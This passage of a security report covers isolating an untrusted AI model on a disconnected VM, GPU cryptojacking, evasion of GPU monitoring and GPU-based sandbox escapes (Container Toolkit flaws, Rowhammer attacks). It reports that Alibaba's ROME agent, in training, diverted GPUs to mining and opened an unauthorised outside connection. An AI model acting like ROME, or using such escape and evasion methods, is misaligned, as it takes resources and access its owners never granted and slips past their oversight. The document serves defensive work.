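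Full VMs have more virtual devices, so there are more places for mistakes. *From Hypervisor to Container* (Baviskar, Sanoj R and Nath, 2026), a survey of 118 papers, describes a testing tool that found 35 previously unknown flaws in two popular VM programs, QEMU and VirtualBox. Earlier escapes from QEMU went through its virtual graphics and network cards. Comparing this figure with the Docker figure can't show which boundary is stronger, because the VM figure comes from a single research project and the Docker figure covers ten years of public reports. The better reason to prefer a VM is still the hypervisor, a second barrier that a container lacks.

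The company would lose little speed by running the model in a virtual machine instead of a container. In Moore and Zenla's tests, Docker took 381 milliseconds to start a container and Edera's lightweight VM took 740 milliseconds longer, a delay that an engineer who is about to load 35 gigabytes of weights won't notice. Edera's processor speed was 2.14% lower than Docker's, and its memory performance was better. Edera was also faster than gVisor and about level with Kata and Firecracker. These are a vendor's measurements of its own product, but independent figures would have to be far worse to matter here. Moore and Zenla put the lowest overhead in earlier studies of virtualisation at 5%. At that rate, an answer that takes a minute would take three seconds longer.

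Full isolation is harder to set up in the cloud. Most rented machines are already VMs, and many don't support running another VM inside them. According to Moore and Zenla, renting a whole physical machine from Amazon starts at more than $4 an hour, while Amazon's smallest virtual machine costs less than one cent an hour. Using a spare desktop computer in the office avoids these problems.

A separate machine also deals with the leaks that Lampson found hardest to block. Programs on the same processor share caches (small stores of recently used data), and one program can sometimes learn what another is doing from how quickly the cache responds. Lu and colleagues do not promise that their system will stop attacks on the processor's internal workings. Moore and Zenla also exclude side channels (signals that a program gives off unintentionally, such as heat), which they call unavoidable on shared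 infrastructure. On a machine with no other users, the model has nobody to spy on or signal to. In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose a similar separation within one computer, where the model and the software that supervises it have separate processor cores and memory.

### What RamaLama covers by default

RamaLama, a free program, downloads a model and runs it in a container, so the engineer doesn't have to assemble one by hand. It uses Podman or Docker as the container engine and usually llama.cpp or vLLM as the inference server. Daniel Walsh of Red Hat explained its defaults in February 2025, when many people were trying models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on their own laptops and wondering whether to trust them.

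When a user starts a chat with RamaLama's "run" command, the container gets read-only access to the model's files and no network connection. When the session ends, RamaLama deletes everything the container wrote. These defaults cover the table's rows for files, network and stored state. They also cover credentials, unless the user passes a key into the container.

RamaLama only partly covers the row for kernel calls. Its container is rootless, has no capabilities and can't gain new privileges. RamaLama also turns on SELinux, a Linux feature that labels files and processes and blocks access between labels that don't match. The kernel flaws of 2026 show that Walsh went too far in writing that a container without capabilities has no means of attacking the host.

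RamaLama gives the container access to GPUs by default, so the company needs to turn this off with the option "--device=none", which the developers suggest for comparing performance on a CPU alone. Without that option, RamaLama looks for a GPU on its first run, and if it finds one, it downloads matching software and passes the GPU into the container. With NVIDIA hardware, it uses every GPU it detects unless the user has chosen particular ones through the CUDA_VISIBLE_DEVICES setting. Leaving that setting blank doesn't block the GPUs, because RamaLama treats a blank value as unset and goes back to its default. Telling the inference server to keep no layers on the GPU doesn't remove the device from the container either.

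GPU access can also weaken the isolation described in other rows of the table. For example, the sample Podman command in NVIDIA's *Support for Container Device Interface* turns off SELinux labelling for the container.

RamaLama's own options include no cap on memory or processor time. Its setting for the number of processor threads only configures the inference server, so hostile code can still start as many threads as the system allows. The engineer can set a time limit for the session and use another option to pass memory and process limits to Podman. The last row, outputs, is entirely up to the engineer, who sees the replies in a terminal window and decides what to do with them.

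If a computer has neither Podman nor Docker, RamaLama tries to run the model directly on it, without a container to serve as the sandbox. The command "ramalama info" shows which engine and which accelerator RamaLama has found, so the engineer should run it before loading anything. The engineer should also use "run" instead of "serve", which opens a port so that other programs can use the model. Some of the example service files that RamaLama can generate include GPU devices, and one switches off SELinux labels.

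### A configuration for the company

The company's best choice is a full VM on a spare desktop with 64 gigabytes of memory, no network connection and nothing else on it. Inside the VM, RamaLama adds a container with almost no extra work. The engineer could set it up as follows.

1. Install a fresh operating system on the desktop. Download the model's files, RamaLama, its container image and current versions of Podman and the VM software, but do not load the model. Record a checksum for each model file (a short code that changes if the file does), so that the company can later confirm that it is deploying what it tested.
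2. Unplug the network cable and turn off the wireless connection until the test is over.
3. Create a VM with 52 gigabytes of memory and no network card, sound, USB, shared folders or shared clipboard. If the desktop has a GPU, do not attach it to the VM.
4. Install the software in the VM and save a snapshot, a copy of the VM's clean state. Then attach the model on a read-only virtual disk.
5. Check with "ramalama info" that Podman is present. Start the model with the network set to "none" and the device option set to "none", even though the first is already the default. Cap the container at 48 gigabytes, limit its processes and end the session after two hours.
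6. Ask invented questions about invented customers, and read the replies as plain text on that machine's screen. Do not follow links or run code from the replies anywhere else.
7. Return to the snapshot after each session. When the test is over, delete the VM and reinstall the desktop's operating system before it rejoins the company's network.

If the model comes only in a format that llama.cpp can't read, the engineer must convert it inside the VM. The 140-gigabyte original and the 35-gigabyte converted copy together need at least 175 gigabytes of disk space, and some conversion tools also need room for a temporary copy. If colleagues want a record of the replies, the engineer can export a single text file to an empty USB drive and erase the drive afterwards.

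Hostile code in this arrangement would have to escape from the container and then from the VM before it could do any damage, and it would then be on an empty machine with no connection to anything. A company without a spare desktop can run the same VM on an ordinary computer, but the hypervisor is then the last barrier, because the host has real files and a network connection. A company can also use a rented cloud VM if it gives the VM no cloud identity and blocks all outbound traffic, including name lookups, but the engineer needs at least one incoming connection to use it. Running only a container on the engineer's work laptop is the weakest option.

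## Why would an attacker want the GPU, and would anyone notice?

Leaving the GPU out of the sandbox removes the part of the computer that an attacker can most easily turn into money. An attacker who controls a GPU can use it to mine cryptocurrency, which is called cryptojacking when done without the owner's permission. Mining can start earning money within minutes, regardless of who owns the machine or what else is on it, whereas stolen customer records need a buyer and a stolen password has to give access to something useful.

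### How mining pays

A cryptocurrency records payments in a series of blocks, and many computers keep a full copy. In a proof-of-work currency, computers called miners compete to add the next block. A miner combines the new block's data with a trial number and puts them through a hash function, a calculation whose result nobody can predict without doing it. If the result falls below a target, the miner wins new coins. Otherwise, it tries another number. The network keeps adjusting the target so that blocks arrive at about the same pace however many miners join.

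No skill is involved, so a miner's income depends on how many attempts it makes compared with everyone else:

coins per hour = coins the network issues per hour × (miner's hash rate ÷ network's hash rate)

The hash rate is the number of attempts per second. A single machine could take months to win, so most miners join a pool, which combines their attempts and divides the coins according to the work each has done. Members send the pool their near misses, called shares, as evidence of that work.

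In cryptojacking, the victim pays for the hardware and electricity that an honest miner would have to buy, so the attacker's profit is the value of the coins mined, minus the mining pool's fee and the cost of breaking in.

This makes far more machines worth using to a thief. When honest mining is profitable, more people join, the network's hash rate rises and everyone's share shrinks, until a typical miner barely covers the costs. A GPU then earns an honest miner almost no profit but still earns a thief the full value of its coins. For the same reason, a thief will use old or inefficient hardware that no honest miner would run.

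### Processors can mine too

The best hardware for mining depends on the cryptocurrency, because each uses different calculations. Bitcoin miners use chips built only for mining, and neither CPUs nor GPUs can compete with them. Some other coins, such as Conflux, suit GPUs because mining them involves many similar calculations that can run at once. Monero suits CPUs because its algorithm makes the miner run short, randomly generated programs. Much like ordinary software, these programs are full of branches and varied instructions, which GPUs handle badly.

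Removing the GPU therefore makes the machine less valuable to miners, but criminals also mine on CPUs. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign whose software checked for at least four CPUs, a minimum the attackers later raised to eight. Many desktop computers have that many cores, so the small company's spare machine could be worth using for mining if hostile code on it could reach the internet.

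The sandbox's limit on processor time reduces mining income roughly in proportion, so a miner limited to a quarter of the processor earns about a quarter as much. Blocking outbound network traffic removes the remaining income. Hostile code can't save its results to send later, because every attempt builds on the latest block and loses its value soon after someone else finds the next one. If the network adds a block every few minutes, a result carried out on a USB drive is worthless by the time it arrives. The company should treat the missing network connection as its main protection against mining, and the processor limit as a backup in case somebody connects the sandbox by mistake.

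### Pearl, a coin mined with the arithmetic of AI

Pearl, a cryptocurrency launched in late April 2026, gives thieves a new reason to look for AI hardware. Its miners multiply matrices, which is also most of what a GPU does when it runs a model. The developers call this proof of useful work, because in principle a company could earn coins from multiplications that its models need anyway.

*The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) studied how Pearl works in practice. A miner chooses two matrices of whole numbers between −64 and 64 and hashes them, so it can't change them later. It then adds noise calculated from that hash, multiplies the noisy matrices piece by piece and hashes the results. If one of those hashes falls below the target, the miner wins. Because of the noise, choosing very simple matrices saves no work.

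Before accepting a win, the network checks that the original numbers were in the permitted range, that the miner did the multiplication and that the hash meets the target. It does not check whether the matrices came from an AI model, and Pearl's sample code fills them with random numbers. Basu searched the most widely used mining program for readable text and found 4,803 pieces related to mining and matrix multiplication but none related to AI software. Such a search can miss disguised code, but the program also used too little GPU memory to hold most language models, so it probably does no useful AI work.

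So a thief needs only a GPU to mine Pearl, without a model or data. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026) says that mining works only on NVIDIA hardware, but Basu wrote a program that also mined on an AMD GPU, and a pool accepted its results.

Basu's program also ran on CPUs, but far more slowly. An eight-core server processor tested 1,283 pieces of matrix a second, while an RTX 3090, a gaming GPU, tested 2.85 million. At Basu's prices, the processor would have earned about six cents a month. The processor version was not well optimised, but even one that ran a hundred times faster would earn only about $6 a month. Removing the GPU therefore takes away nearly all the money an attacker could make from mining Pearl, though not from mining Monero.

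Basu also estimated how many coins various GPUs earned per hour in May 2026, and valued the coins at the June price of $0.76 each. The table extends those estimates to one GPU running for 30 days. The renter in the last column pays $0.10 to $1.50 an hour, depending on the GPU.

| GPU | Coins per hour | A thief's income in a month | An honest renter's profit in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti (gaming) | 0.22 | $120 | $48 |
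| RTX 3090 (gaming) | 0.26 | $142 | −$2 |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 0.88 | $482 | $86 |
| H100 (data centre) | 2.15 | $1,176 | $96 |

An H100, a GPU that AI companies commonly use, would have earned 2.15 × $0.76, or about $1.63 an hour. A thief running a server with eight of them for 720 hours would have made about $9,400. Someone who rented the same server at $1.50 per GPU per hour would have kept only about $770.

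The victim can lose more than the thief gains. At the median H100 rental price in Basu's survey, $4.18 an hour, a company would have spent about $24,000 on that month of computing.

### How far to trust these figures

Basu's test earned much less than the table implies. He ran the standard mining program for about eight hours on several rented RTX 3090s and received 1.2477 coins. He paid about $5.70 in total, at $0.17 to $0.28 per GPU per hour, so he rented 20 to 34 GPU-hours. At the table's rate of 0.26 coins an hour, those GPUs should have earned five to nine coins.

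The study does not explain this gap. The run lasted only eight hours, and the pool may have owed Basu more coins when it ended, so the table may be off by less than the gap suggests. But if H100s fell short by the same proportion, a month on eight of them would have been worth about $1,300 to $2,200 instead of $9,400. The study's prices are also inconsistent. Basu reports a loss of $5.44 on the run, which fits a price of about $0.21 per coin. At $0.76, the loss would have been about $4.75.

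The earnings in the table may also come from a short period when mining paid unusually well. Basu's estimate of the whole network's income assumes 800 blocks a day, and the table's hourly earnings are consistent with that pace. Pearl's target is one block every 3 minutes and 14 seconds, or about 445 a day, according to Suprnova, a mining pool. Kryptex (2026), another pool, reported a block every 136 seconds on 3 June, or about 635 a day. Miners had evidently been joining faster than the network could raise the difficulty, so they temporarily earned more coins than the designers intended.

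Earnings were already falling by then. Tom's Hardware reports that the daily income from one RTX 5090, a high-end gaming GPU, fell from about $33.80 to $17.19 by the end of May. Competition kept growing after that, as the network's hash rate rose from 24 exahashes (24 billion billion attempts) per second in late May, according to Basu, to 45.52 exahashes per second on 19 July, according to Kryptex's *PRL mining pool* (2026).

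The price has moved even more. Edubourse's *Pearl (PEARL)* (2026) records a low of about $0.14 on 23 July and a high of about $2.48 on 23 November. On 5 December, the roughly 400 million coins in circulation were worth about $564 million, or about $1.41 each.

Basu's table implies a hash rate of about 580 trillion attempts per second for an H100. If the network were still its July size and produced blocks at the intended pace, an H100 would earn roughly 0.63 coins an hour. Eight would earn about 3,600 coins a month, worth about $5,100 at the December price but only about $500 at the July low. The December figure is probably too high, because a tenfold rise in price must have attracted more miners. A defender can't assume that GPUs are always worth thousands of dollars a month to a thief, but GPUs that weren't worth a thief's effort in July could easily have become so by November.

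Honest demand for GPUs also grew. Basu found that after the standard mining program came out on 15 May, rents for cheaper GPUs on the rental site vast.ai rose by 38%, and the proportion in use rose from 57% to 94%. Rents for data-centre GPUs rose by 15% over the same period. Basu attributes the 23-percentage-point difference to Pearl, which is reasonable only if rents for both kinds of GPU would otherwise have followed the same trend. The rents had been steady for the previous six months, however, which makes a coincidence less likely.

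### What thieves have done with AI machines

Criminals were hijacking AI hardware for mining well before Pearl existed. ShadowRay 2.0, a campaign that Lumelsky and Elbaz investigated for the security company Oligo, targeted Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work across many machines. The attackers got in through management pages that owners had left open to the internet without a login. Ray then made it easy to run a miner on every machine in a group, because it is designed to distribute jobs that way.

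Oligo identified the campaign in early November 2025 and saw signs that it might have begun in September 2024. If so, it ran for more than a year before anyone described it publicly. More than 230,000 Ray servers were open to the internet at the time. That figure counts possible targets rather than compromised servers, and it includes some decoys set up by researchers. At least one group of machines that the attackers took over had a terabyte of memory.

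The attackers mined Monero and looked for NVIDIA GPUs, especially A100s, which cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent. They also removed miners that rival criminals had installed on the same machines. GitLab, which hosted their software, closed their account on 5 November, but they had a replacement running on GitHub within days.

Wiz, another security company, reports that besides mining, the attackers took cloud login tokens, source code, datasets and private AI models. A company that finds a miner on its server should therefore assume the intruder has copied everything the server could read. It should delete the miner and also replace its passwords and keys.

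A smaller campaign targeted ComfyUI, a program for generating images with AI models. *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) reports that Censys researchers found the attacker's files on an open server in March 2026. More than 1,000 ComfyUI servers, not counting decoys, were then reachable from the internet. The attacker's software scanned lists of cloud addresses and exploited add-ons that let visitors run code.

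According to the attacker's own logs, the software scanned about 6,400 addresses in one round and found 624 ComfyUI servers. It flagged 214 of them as vulnerable and recorded 97 successful break-ins. Some servers on the attacker's lists required a login, so a few entries may be mistakes, but Censys confirmed that many of the others were open. Each captured machine could mine Monero on its CPU and Conflux on its GPU at the same time. The attacker also appeared to be preparing to sell internet connections routed through the victims' machines.

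Neither campaign needed a malicious model. Szabo and Hadad showed that a model file can start a miner, but Ali and Case found none in their survey. The small company is probably more likely to get a miner through a badly configured server after launch than through the model it is testing now.

### ROME, an agent that mined without being told to

A third case, which involved no criminal, concerns ROME, an agent that a team at the Chinese company Alibaba built to carry out long programming tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes ROME's training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a good score. The model must be able to run code during this kind of training.

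Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. They included attempts to reach other machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team at first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the violations kept coming back at irregular intervals and in different training runs.

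The engineers then compared the alert times with the training records. The suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused it. The agent had diverted GPUs from its own training to mining and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. Neither action was requested in its tasks or needed to complete them.

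The team describes the behaviour as a side effect of training an agent that can use tools freely. It doesn't say which coin the agent mined, how much it earned or how long the mining went on. One incident can't show how common such behaviour is, but it shows that unauthorised mining doesn't require an attacker. If the company lets an agent run programs on a machine with a GPU and a network connection, the agent has everything it needs to mine.

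The team learned about the mining from a firewall warning, not from anyone watching the GPUs or the training progress, even though the mining was taking computing power away from training. People expect the GPUs on a training server to be busy.

### Does mining look like AI work?

Basu's study gives some reason to think that a thief's mining program could be noticed, even though it multiplies matrices like the programs the machine was bought to run. Basu mined Pearl on an RTX 3090 and an AMD MI300X, recorded what the GPU makers' own monitoring tools reported, and compared it with what he would expect from a language model answering questions.

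| Reading | Pearl mining, measured | Inference, as Basu expects it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory in use | 2.7–3.7 GB | 16–40 GB |
| Time spent calculating | 95–100% | Regular dips |
| Use of memory bandwidth | Below 30% | 60–80% |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the GPU can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units. A typical language model has to read nearly all its weights to write each word or part of a word. For the company's model, that means moving about 35 gigabytes and doing only a little arithmetic with each number. A miner loads a piece of a matrix and uses it for many multiplications, so it moves far less data for the same amount of arithmetic.

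The difference is real for a chatbot with one user, but it shrinks as a server gets busier. An inference server usually answers several people at once and loads each weight once for all of them, so the arithmetic grows while the amount of data it moves hardly changes. Reading a long document and training also involve a lot of arithmetic at once. Basu did not measure any of these cases. His inference column shows what he expected, and his claim that it would hold even for large groups of requests is doubtful.

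The usual measure of GPU use doesn't help much either. NVIDIA's standard tool reports the percentage of time the GPU was running something, however lightly, so a legitimate inference server with a steady stream of requests can show nearly 100%, just as a miner can.

The criminals in ShadowRay 2.0 did not match Basu's mining profile. They limited their processor use to about 60%, and Wiz says they limited GPU use in the same way. On one machine, Lumelsky and Elbaz found 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory in use, which they attributed to a hidden miner, though some of it may have belonged to the owner's programs. Even so, an alarm for a fully busy GPU with little in its memory would probably not have gone off.

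Basu also gives no error rate for telling the two kinds of work apart, and whether an alarm is usable depends on that rate. Suppose a cloud provider checks 1,000 GPUs every hour, one of them is mining, and the alarm catches 95% of mining but wrongly flags 1% of honest work. The staff would get about ten false alarms an hour and usually one real one. After a few days, they might well stop checking the alarms. With the same software, the small company would get a false alarm from its single GPU about once every four days, which is annoying but bearable.

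### What changes when the miner adapts

Some miners are easy to notice. In April 2026, the ComfyUI attacker released a new version that reserved the GPU for itself. An owner who tried to generate a picture would probably have got an error message, which would be a good reason to investigate. A more patient attacker accepts less income to remain on the machine longer.

The trade-off can be expensive for the thief. A miner that uses 60% of a GPU, and only during an eight-hour working day, does a fifth as much work as one running at full capacity around the clock. On Basu's optimistic figures, its monthly income from eight H100s would fall from about $9,400 to about $1,900. It would also compete with real users at the busiest time of day, slowing their answers. Monitoring that forces a thief to be this careful therefore removes most of the income, even if it never catches anyone.

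Pearl could improve the disguise. Its developers offer a way to combine mining with vLLM, the inference server, so that the multiplications used to answer a user's question also count towards mining a coin. Basu estimates that this would reduce a miner's hash rate by 10–30%. If an attacker secretly altered a company's inference server in this way, the GPU readings would look like those of a working language model because the GPU would be running one. Basu found no sign that ordinary miners do this. They earn more by multiplying random numbers, but an attacker who values secrecy might still choose to combine mining with inference.

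Better GPU readings alone will not settle the matter, so the company needs other evidence. It can start by checking where the readings come from. In the ShadowRay campaign, Ray's own dashboard showed 0% GPU use while the miner was running, because the dashboard did not count the program using the GPU. When the ComfyUI attacker's software had administrator rights, it hid its files and processes from the usual commands for listing them. If the engineer suspects a VM, they should take readings from the host or the cloud provider rather than from inside the VM.

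The engineer can also compare the GPU's activity with the work it has been given. An inference server's GPU should be nearly idle when nobody is using the server. If the GPU was busy from midnight to six but the server answered no questions, somebody needs to find out why. This check catches a miner that runs outside working hours, whatever calculations it performs. To check for mining during the day, the engineer can record how many words per second the server produces when it is new and watch for an unexplained drop.

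Electricity use gives a similar clue for a machine in the office. Basu's estimate for the whole Pearl network works out to 350 watts per GPU, or about 250 kilowatt-hours a month if the GPU runs constantly. A small office might well notice that on its bill. A cloud bill is less helpful, because a company that rents a server by the month pays the same whether the GPU is idle or mining. The bill rises only if the company has set its service to rent more machines automatically when the existing ones are busy, in which case a miner could quickly become expensive.

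The connection to the pool is the hardest thing for a miner to do without. Suprnova adjusts share difficulty so that each member sends a share about every ten seconds, or more than 8,000 a day. These messages are small but continue for as long as the mining does. Mining more slowly or alongside real AI work doesn't remove the connection.

Looking for the names of known mining pools is a weak way to find that connection. The ShadowRay attackers encrypted their mining traffic and sent it through the port that secure websites use, so it resembled ordinary browsing. The ComfyUI attacker had a private server to relay the traffic if the miners could not reach the usual pool, and that server would not have been on a list of known pools.

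A list of permitted destinations works better. Once an inference server has its model and software, it rarely needs to initiate connections to the internet, so the company can block all outgoing connections except the few it has approved. It should also log every blocked attempt and have someone read the log. Blocking the connections stops the miner from earning anything, and the company can see from the log that something on the server has been trying to get out.

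## How does GPU access weaken the sandbox itself?

A cryptocurrency miner costs its victim money but stays inside the sandbox. Hostile code can also use the GPU to escape. Adding a GPU to a sandbox expands its trusted computing base, the set of components its isolation depends on, to include the GPU driver, the firmware (software built into the device) and, for a container, the tool that makes the GPU available inside it.

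Leaving the GPU out is not always practical. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) wanted sandboxes for AI research to support GPU computing. They worried that researchers would break the security of any sandbox that did not work with their usual tools.

### What the sandbox has to trust

Attaching an NVIDIA GPU to a container lets hostile code send requests to the kernel part of NVIDIA's driver, a large piece of code that it could not otherwise reach. According to *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), this part of the driver allocates GPU memory, switches the GPU between programs and moves data to and from the host. It also sets up page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory and so keep each program in its own area. The driver does this for every program, including hostile ones.

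On 30 September 2026, NVIDIA released fixes for 98 flaws in its driver. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report, counts 63 as high severity and 35 as medium. They included memory errors like those in llama.cpp's file reader, and some could let an attacker run code or gain privileges. An attacker needs only one flaw that hostile code can reach from inside a container, but the total covers Windows as well as Linux and doesn't show how many of the flaws are reachable that way.

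The GPU has its own privileged parts. A small built-in processor runs the firmware that starts the GPU and manages its resources, and a memory management unit applies the page tables. Both send messages to the driver by direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write the host's memory without going through the CPU. DMA is fast, but the kernel can't check each access the way it checks a program's request to open a file.

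The input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) does that checking in hardware. The operating system gives it a list of the memory areas each device may use, and the IOMMU blocks access to any others. Without a working IOMMU, an attacker who controlled the GPU could read or change anything in the host's memory, including the kernel. Even with one, the GPU can still write to the areas that the driver has set aside for it. These include the buffers that hold its messages to the driver, and the IOMMU does not check the contents of those messages.

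### Path errors in the Container Toolkit

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit is the standard way to give a container access to a GPU. It runs on the host with administrator rights and, as the container starts, adds the GPU's device files and the libraries that programs need to use the GPU. To put them in the right place, the Toolkit has to follow file paths inside the container's image, the packaged files it starts from. A hostile image can contain a path that leads to the host's files instead.

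Wiz reported one such flaw, CVE-2024-0132, in September 2024. An attacker who supplied the container image could access the host's whole file system and then take control of the machine. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) classes it as a time-of-check time-of-use flaw, in which an attacker changes something after a program checks it but before the program uses it. NVIDIA released a fix within a month, but iThome, a Taiwanese news site, reported in February 2025 that the fix was initially incomplete.

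CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces NVIDIA's notice about two later flaws, one with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes another time-of-check time-of-use flaw, with a score of 8.5, and offers no workaround other than updating. The table also covers the GPU Operator, which installs the Toolkit on groups of machines. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists the Operator versions affected by the newest flaw.

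| Flaw | What goes wrong | Affected Toolkit versions | Repaired in | Affected GPU Operator versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | A file changes between check and use | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 (at first incompletely) | Up to 24.6.1 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | A set-up step runs the attacker's code with raised privileges | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 | Up to 25.3.0 |
| CVE-2025-23267 | A set-up step follows a misleading link | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 | Up to 25.3.0 |
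| CVE-2026-24260 | Something changes between check and use | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 | Up to 26.3.1 |

Such mistakes are common across container software. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bulkhead*, trace them to the file system layer in the Linux kernel, which the host and its containers share. When a privileged program on the host follows a path that a container controls, the kernel can't determine whether the file it leads to belongs to the container or the host. Each tool therefore has to check this itself, and developers of add-ons such as GPU tools may not realise that they need to.

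Fan and colleagues counted 47 publicly reported flaws of this kind over the past decade. They built a system that uses language models to search for the same underlying mistake in different programs and then tries out each suspected flaw. It found 20 new flaws in 18 of the 82 container projects they examined. Repairs don't always last. A flaw from 2019 returned in 2021, when developers changed the same code to repair another flaw, and it went unnoticed until 2023.

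The small company's risk depends largely on who made the container image. The attack that Wiz found needs a hostile image, so an engineer can reduce the risk by taking the image from the developers of a well-known inference server and adding only the model's files. An unknown publisher's ready-made image, with the model already inside, is more convenient but much riskier on a machine with a GPU. Disconnecting the machine from the internet does not prevent this kind of escape, because the hostile image is already on it. Wiz therefore recommends adding a stronger barrier, such as a VM.

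### Flipped bits in the GPU's memory

Updating the Toolkit removes its known flaws, but some weaknesses are in the hardware. GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in closely packed rows. If a program accesses one row many times in quick succession, charge can leak from cells in the neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade, but first showed it on NVIDIA GPUs in 2025.

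The earliest GPU attacks could only damage data, for example by making a model less accurate. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues went further by flipping bits in page tables, which NVIDIA GPUs keep in the same memory as users' data. The flipped bit made an entry in the attacking program's own page table point to another page table. The program could then rewrite its own permissions to read and change everything in the GPU's memory. To start the attack, it needed only permission to run ordinary GPU code.

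The researchers tested this on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. While another program was using the same GPU to exchange encryption keys, the attacking program recovered the private key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. This 4.4% success rate is high enough to worry about because the key was in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds each time. They also showed that an attacker could copy a language model's weights from the GPU.

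In another test, they changed a single instruction in the copy of NVIDIA's mathematics library running on the GPU. The accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The models' speed changed by less than 7%. The weights were intact, so an owner who compared them with the original file would have found nothing wrong.

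In the most serious result, the program gained root access, or full administrator control, on the host. Once it controlled the GPU's page tables, it could direct the GPU to the host's memory. The IOMMU was on and blocked access to everything except the driver's own buffers. But the driver was designed for only trusted parts of the GPU to write to those buffers, and it used many of the values without checking them. Lin and colleagues found dozens of these missing checks in the driver's code. They got root access by altering one message, which made the driver overwrite kernel memory that the GPU itself could not reach.

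For the attack to work, the GPU must allow programs to use unified virtual memory, which moves data between GPU and host automatically, and the attacker must already have learned certain kernel addresses through another leak. The researchers got real bit-flips only on the A6000. They saw none on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU or an L4 server GPU, so they simulated them. The final step worked on both, because it depends on mistakes in the driver and not on the GPU model. NVIDIA could block that step by making the driver check every value it receives from the GPU, but preventing the flips is harder.

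A hostile model also needs a way to run its own GPU code. Weights in a safe format, loaded by an ordinary inference server, are very unlikely to produce the unusual memory access pattern that Rowhammer requires. Custom Python code in the model's package or an agent with permission to run programs could produce it.

### What error correction costs, and what it stops

GPUBreach worked only with error-correcting code (ECC) turned off. ECC stores extra bits that let the GPU detect and repair a flipped bit. On GPUs like the A6000, it takes up 6.25% of the memory and reduces speed by up to 10%. The company's 35-gigabyte model would still fit in the remaining 45 gigabytes, and an answer that normally takes a minute would take about six seconds longer at worst. These losses are small, but Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default on such GPUs.

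ECC is less reliable than it had seemed. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed how to concentrate more of the memory accesses on the rows next to the target. With ECC off, this flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 45 in GPUBreach. Finding weak cells and gaining control on that GPU took 1.1 minutes in total, down from almost 22 hours with an older Rowhammer method.

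With so many flips, some occur close together. The ECC on these GPUs protects data in 16-byte blocks and can repair one flipped bit in a block or detect two, but three flips can cause it to change a correct bit and treat the error as fixed. With ECC on, the researchers tested four of the A6000's memory banks and found 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not repair, and one silent error caused by three flips in the same block.

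A detected error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. The researchers could cause about one such error an hour. If a cloud machine took 18 minutes to recover each time, it would be out of service for about five and a half hours a day.

Both kinds of error could also give an attacker control of the host. The silent error led to root access even with the IOMMU on. After a detected error, the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds. That was long enough to take over the host if the IOMMU was off, which is a common default on Ubuntu Linux. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable for this attack.

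The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says that the attack gains root access on four GPU models with ECC on. The paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. The researchers rented the other three (the RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000), and the provider did not let them turn ECC on. The A5000 is unlikely to be safer, though, because with ECC off it had more than three times as many bit flips per gigabyte as the A6000.

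ECC is still worth turning on because it gives the defender time. With ECC on, the researchers needed about four days to find suitable weak cells without setting off errors, and then less than two minutes to gain control of the GPU's memory. Ending each session after two hours and deleting the sandbox would keep interrupting the search. An attacker who saved the results somewhere else might still resume later on the same GPU, since its weak cells stay in the same places.

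OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research, summarises NVIDIA's advice on GPUThor. NVIDIA recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, choosing data-centre GPUs for more sensitive work, and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. A driver update alone does not fix the problem. NVIDIA also says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. "Limit" fits the results better, because the silent error got past a working IOMMU, though such errors were much rarer than those that required the IOMMU to be off.

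The advice to choose data-centre GPUs has some support. In GPUThor, Lin and colleagues found no Rowhammer bit flips on the GPUs they tested with HBM (the stacked memory that most data-centre GPUs use), with GDDR6X, or on newer GPUs with GDDR6. Those GPUs may have better defences, or they may be vulnerable to a different access pattern that nobody has found yet. GPUs with ECC also looked safe from Rowhammer until GPUThor showed otherwise.

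Monitoring the ECC error count can also help, because an attack causes many errors that ECC repairs and counts. A sudden rise is a good reason to stop the sandbox. The counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so the engineer should check it often rather than wait for a monthly report.

### A leak between MIG partitions

Owners of expensive GPUs often divide them among several users. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature does this in hardware by giving each user a partition with its own share of the GPU's memory and arithmetic units. NVIDIA advertises strong isolation between partitions, but *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) found a component that the partitions still share on the GH200, a module that combines a CPU and a data-centre GPU.

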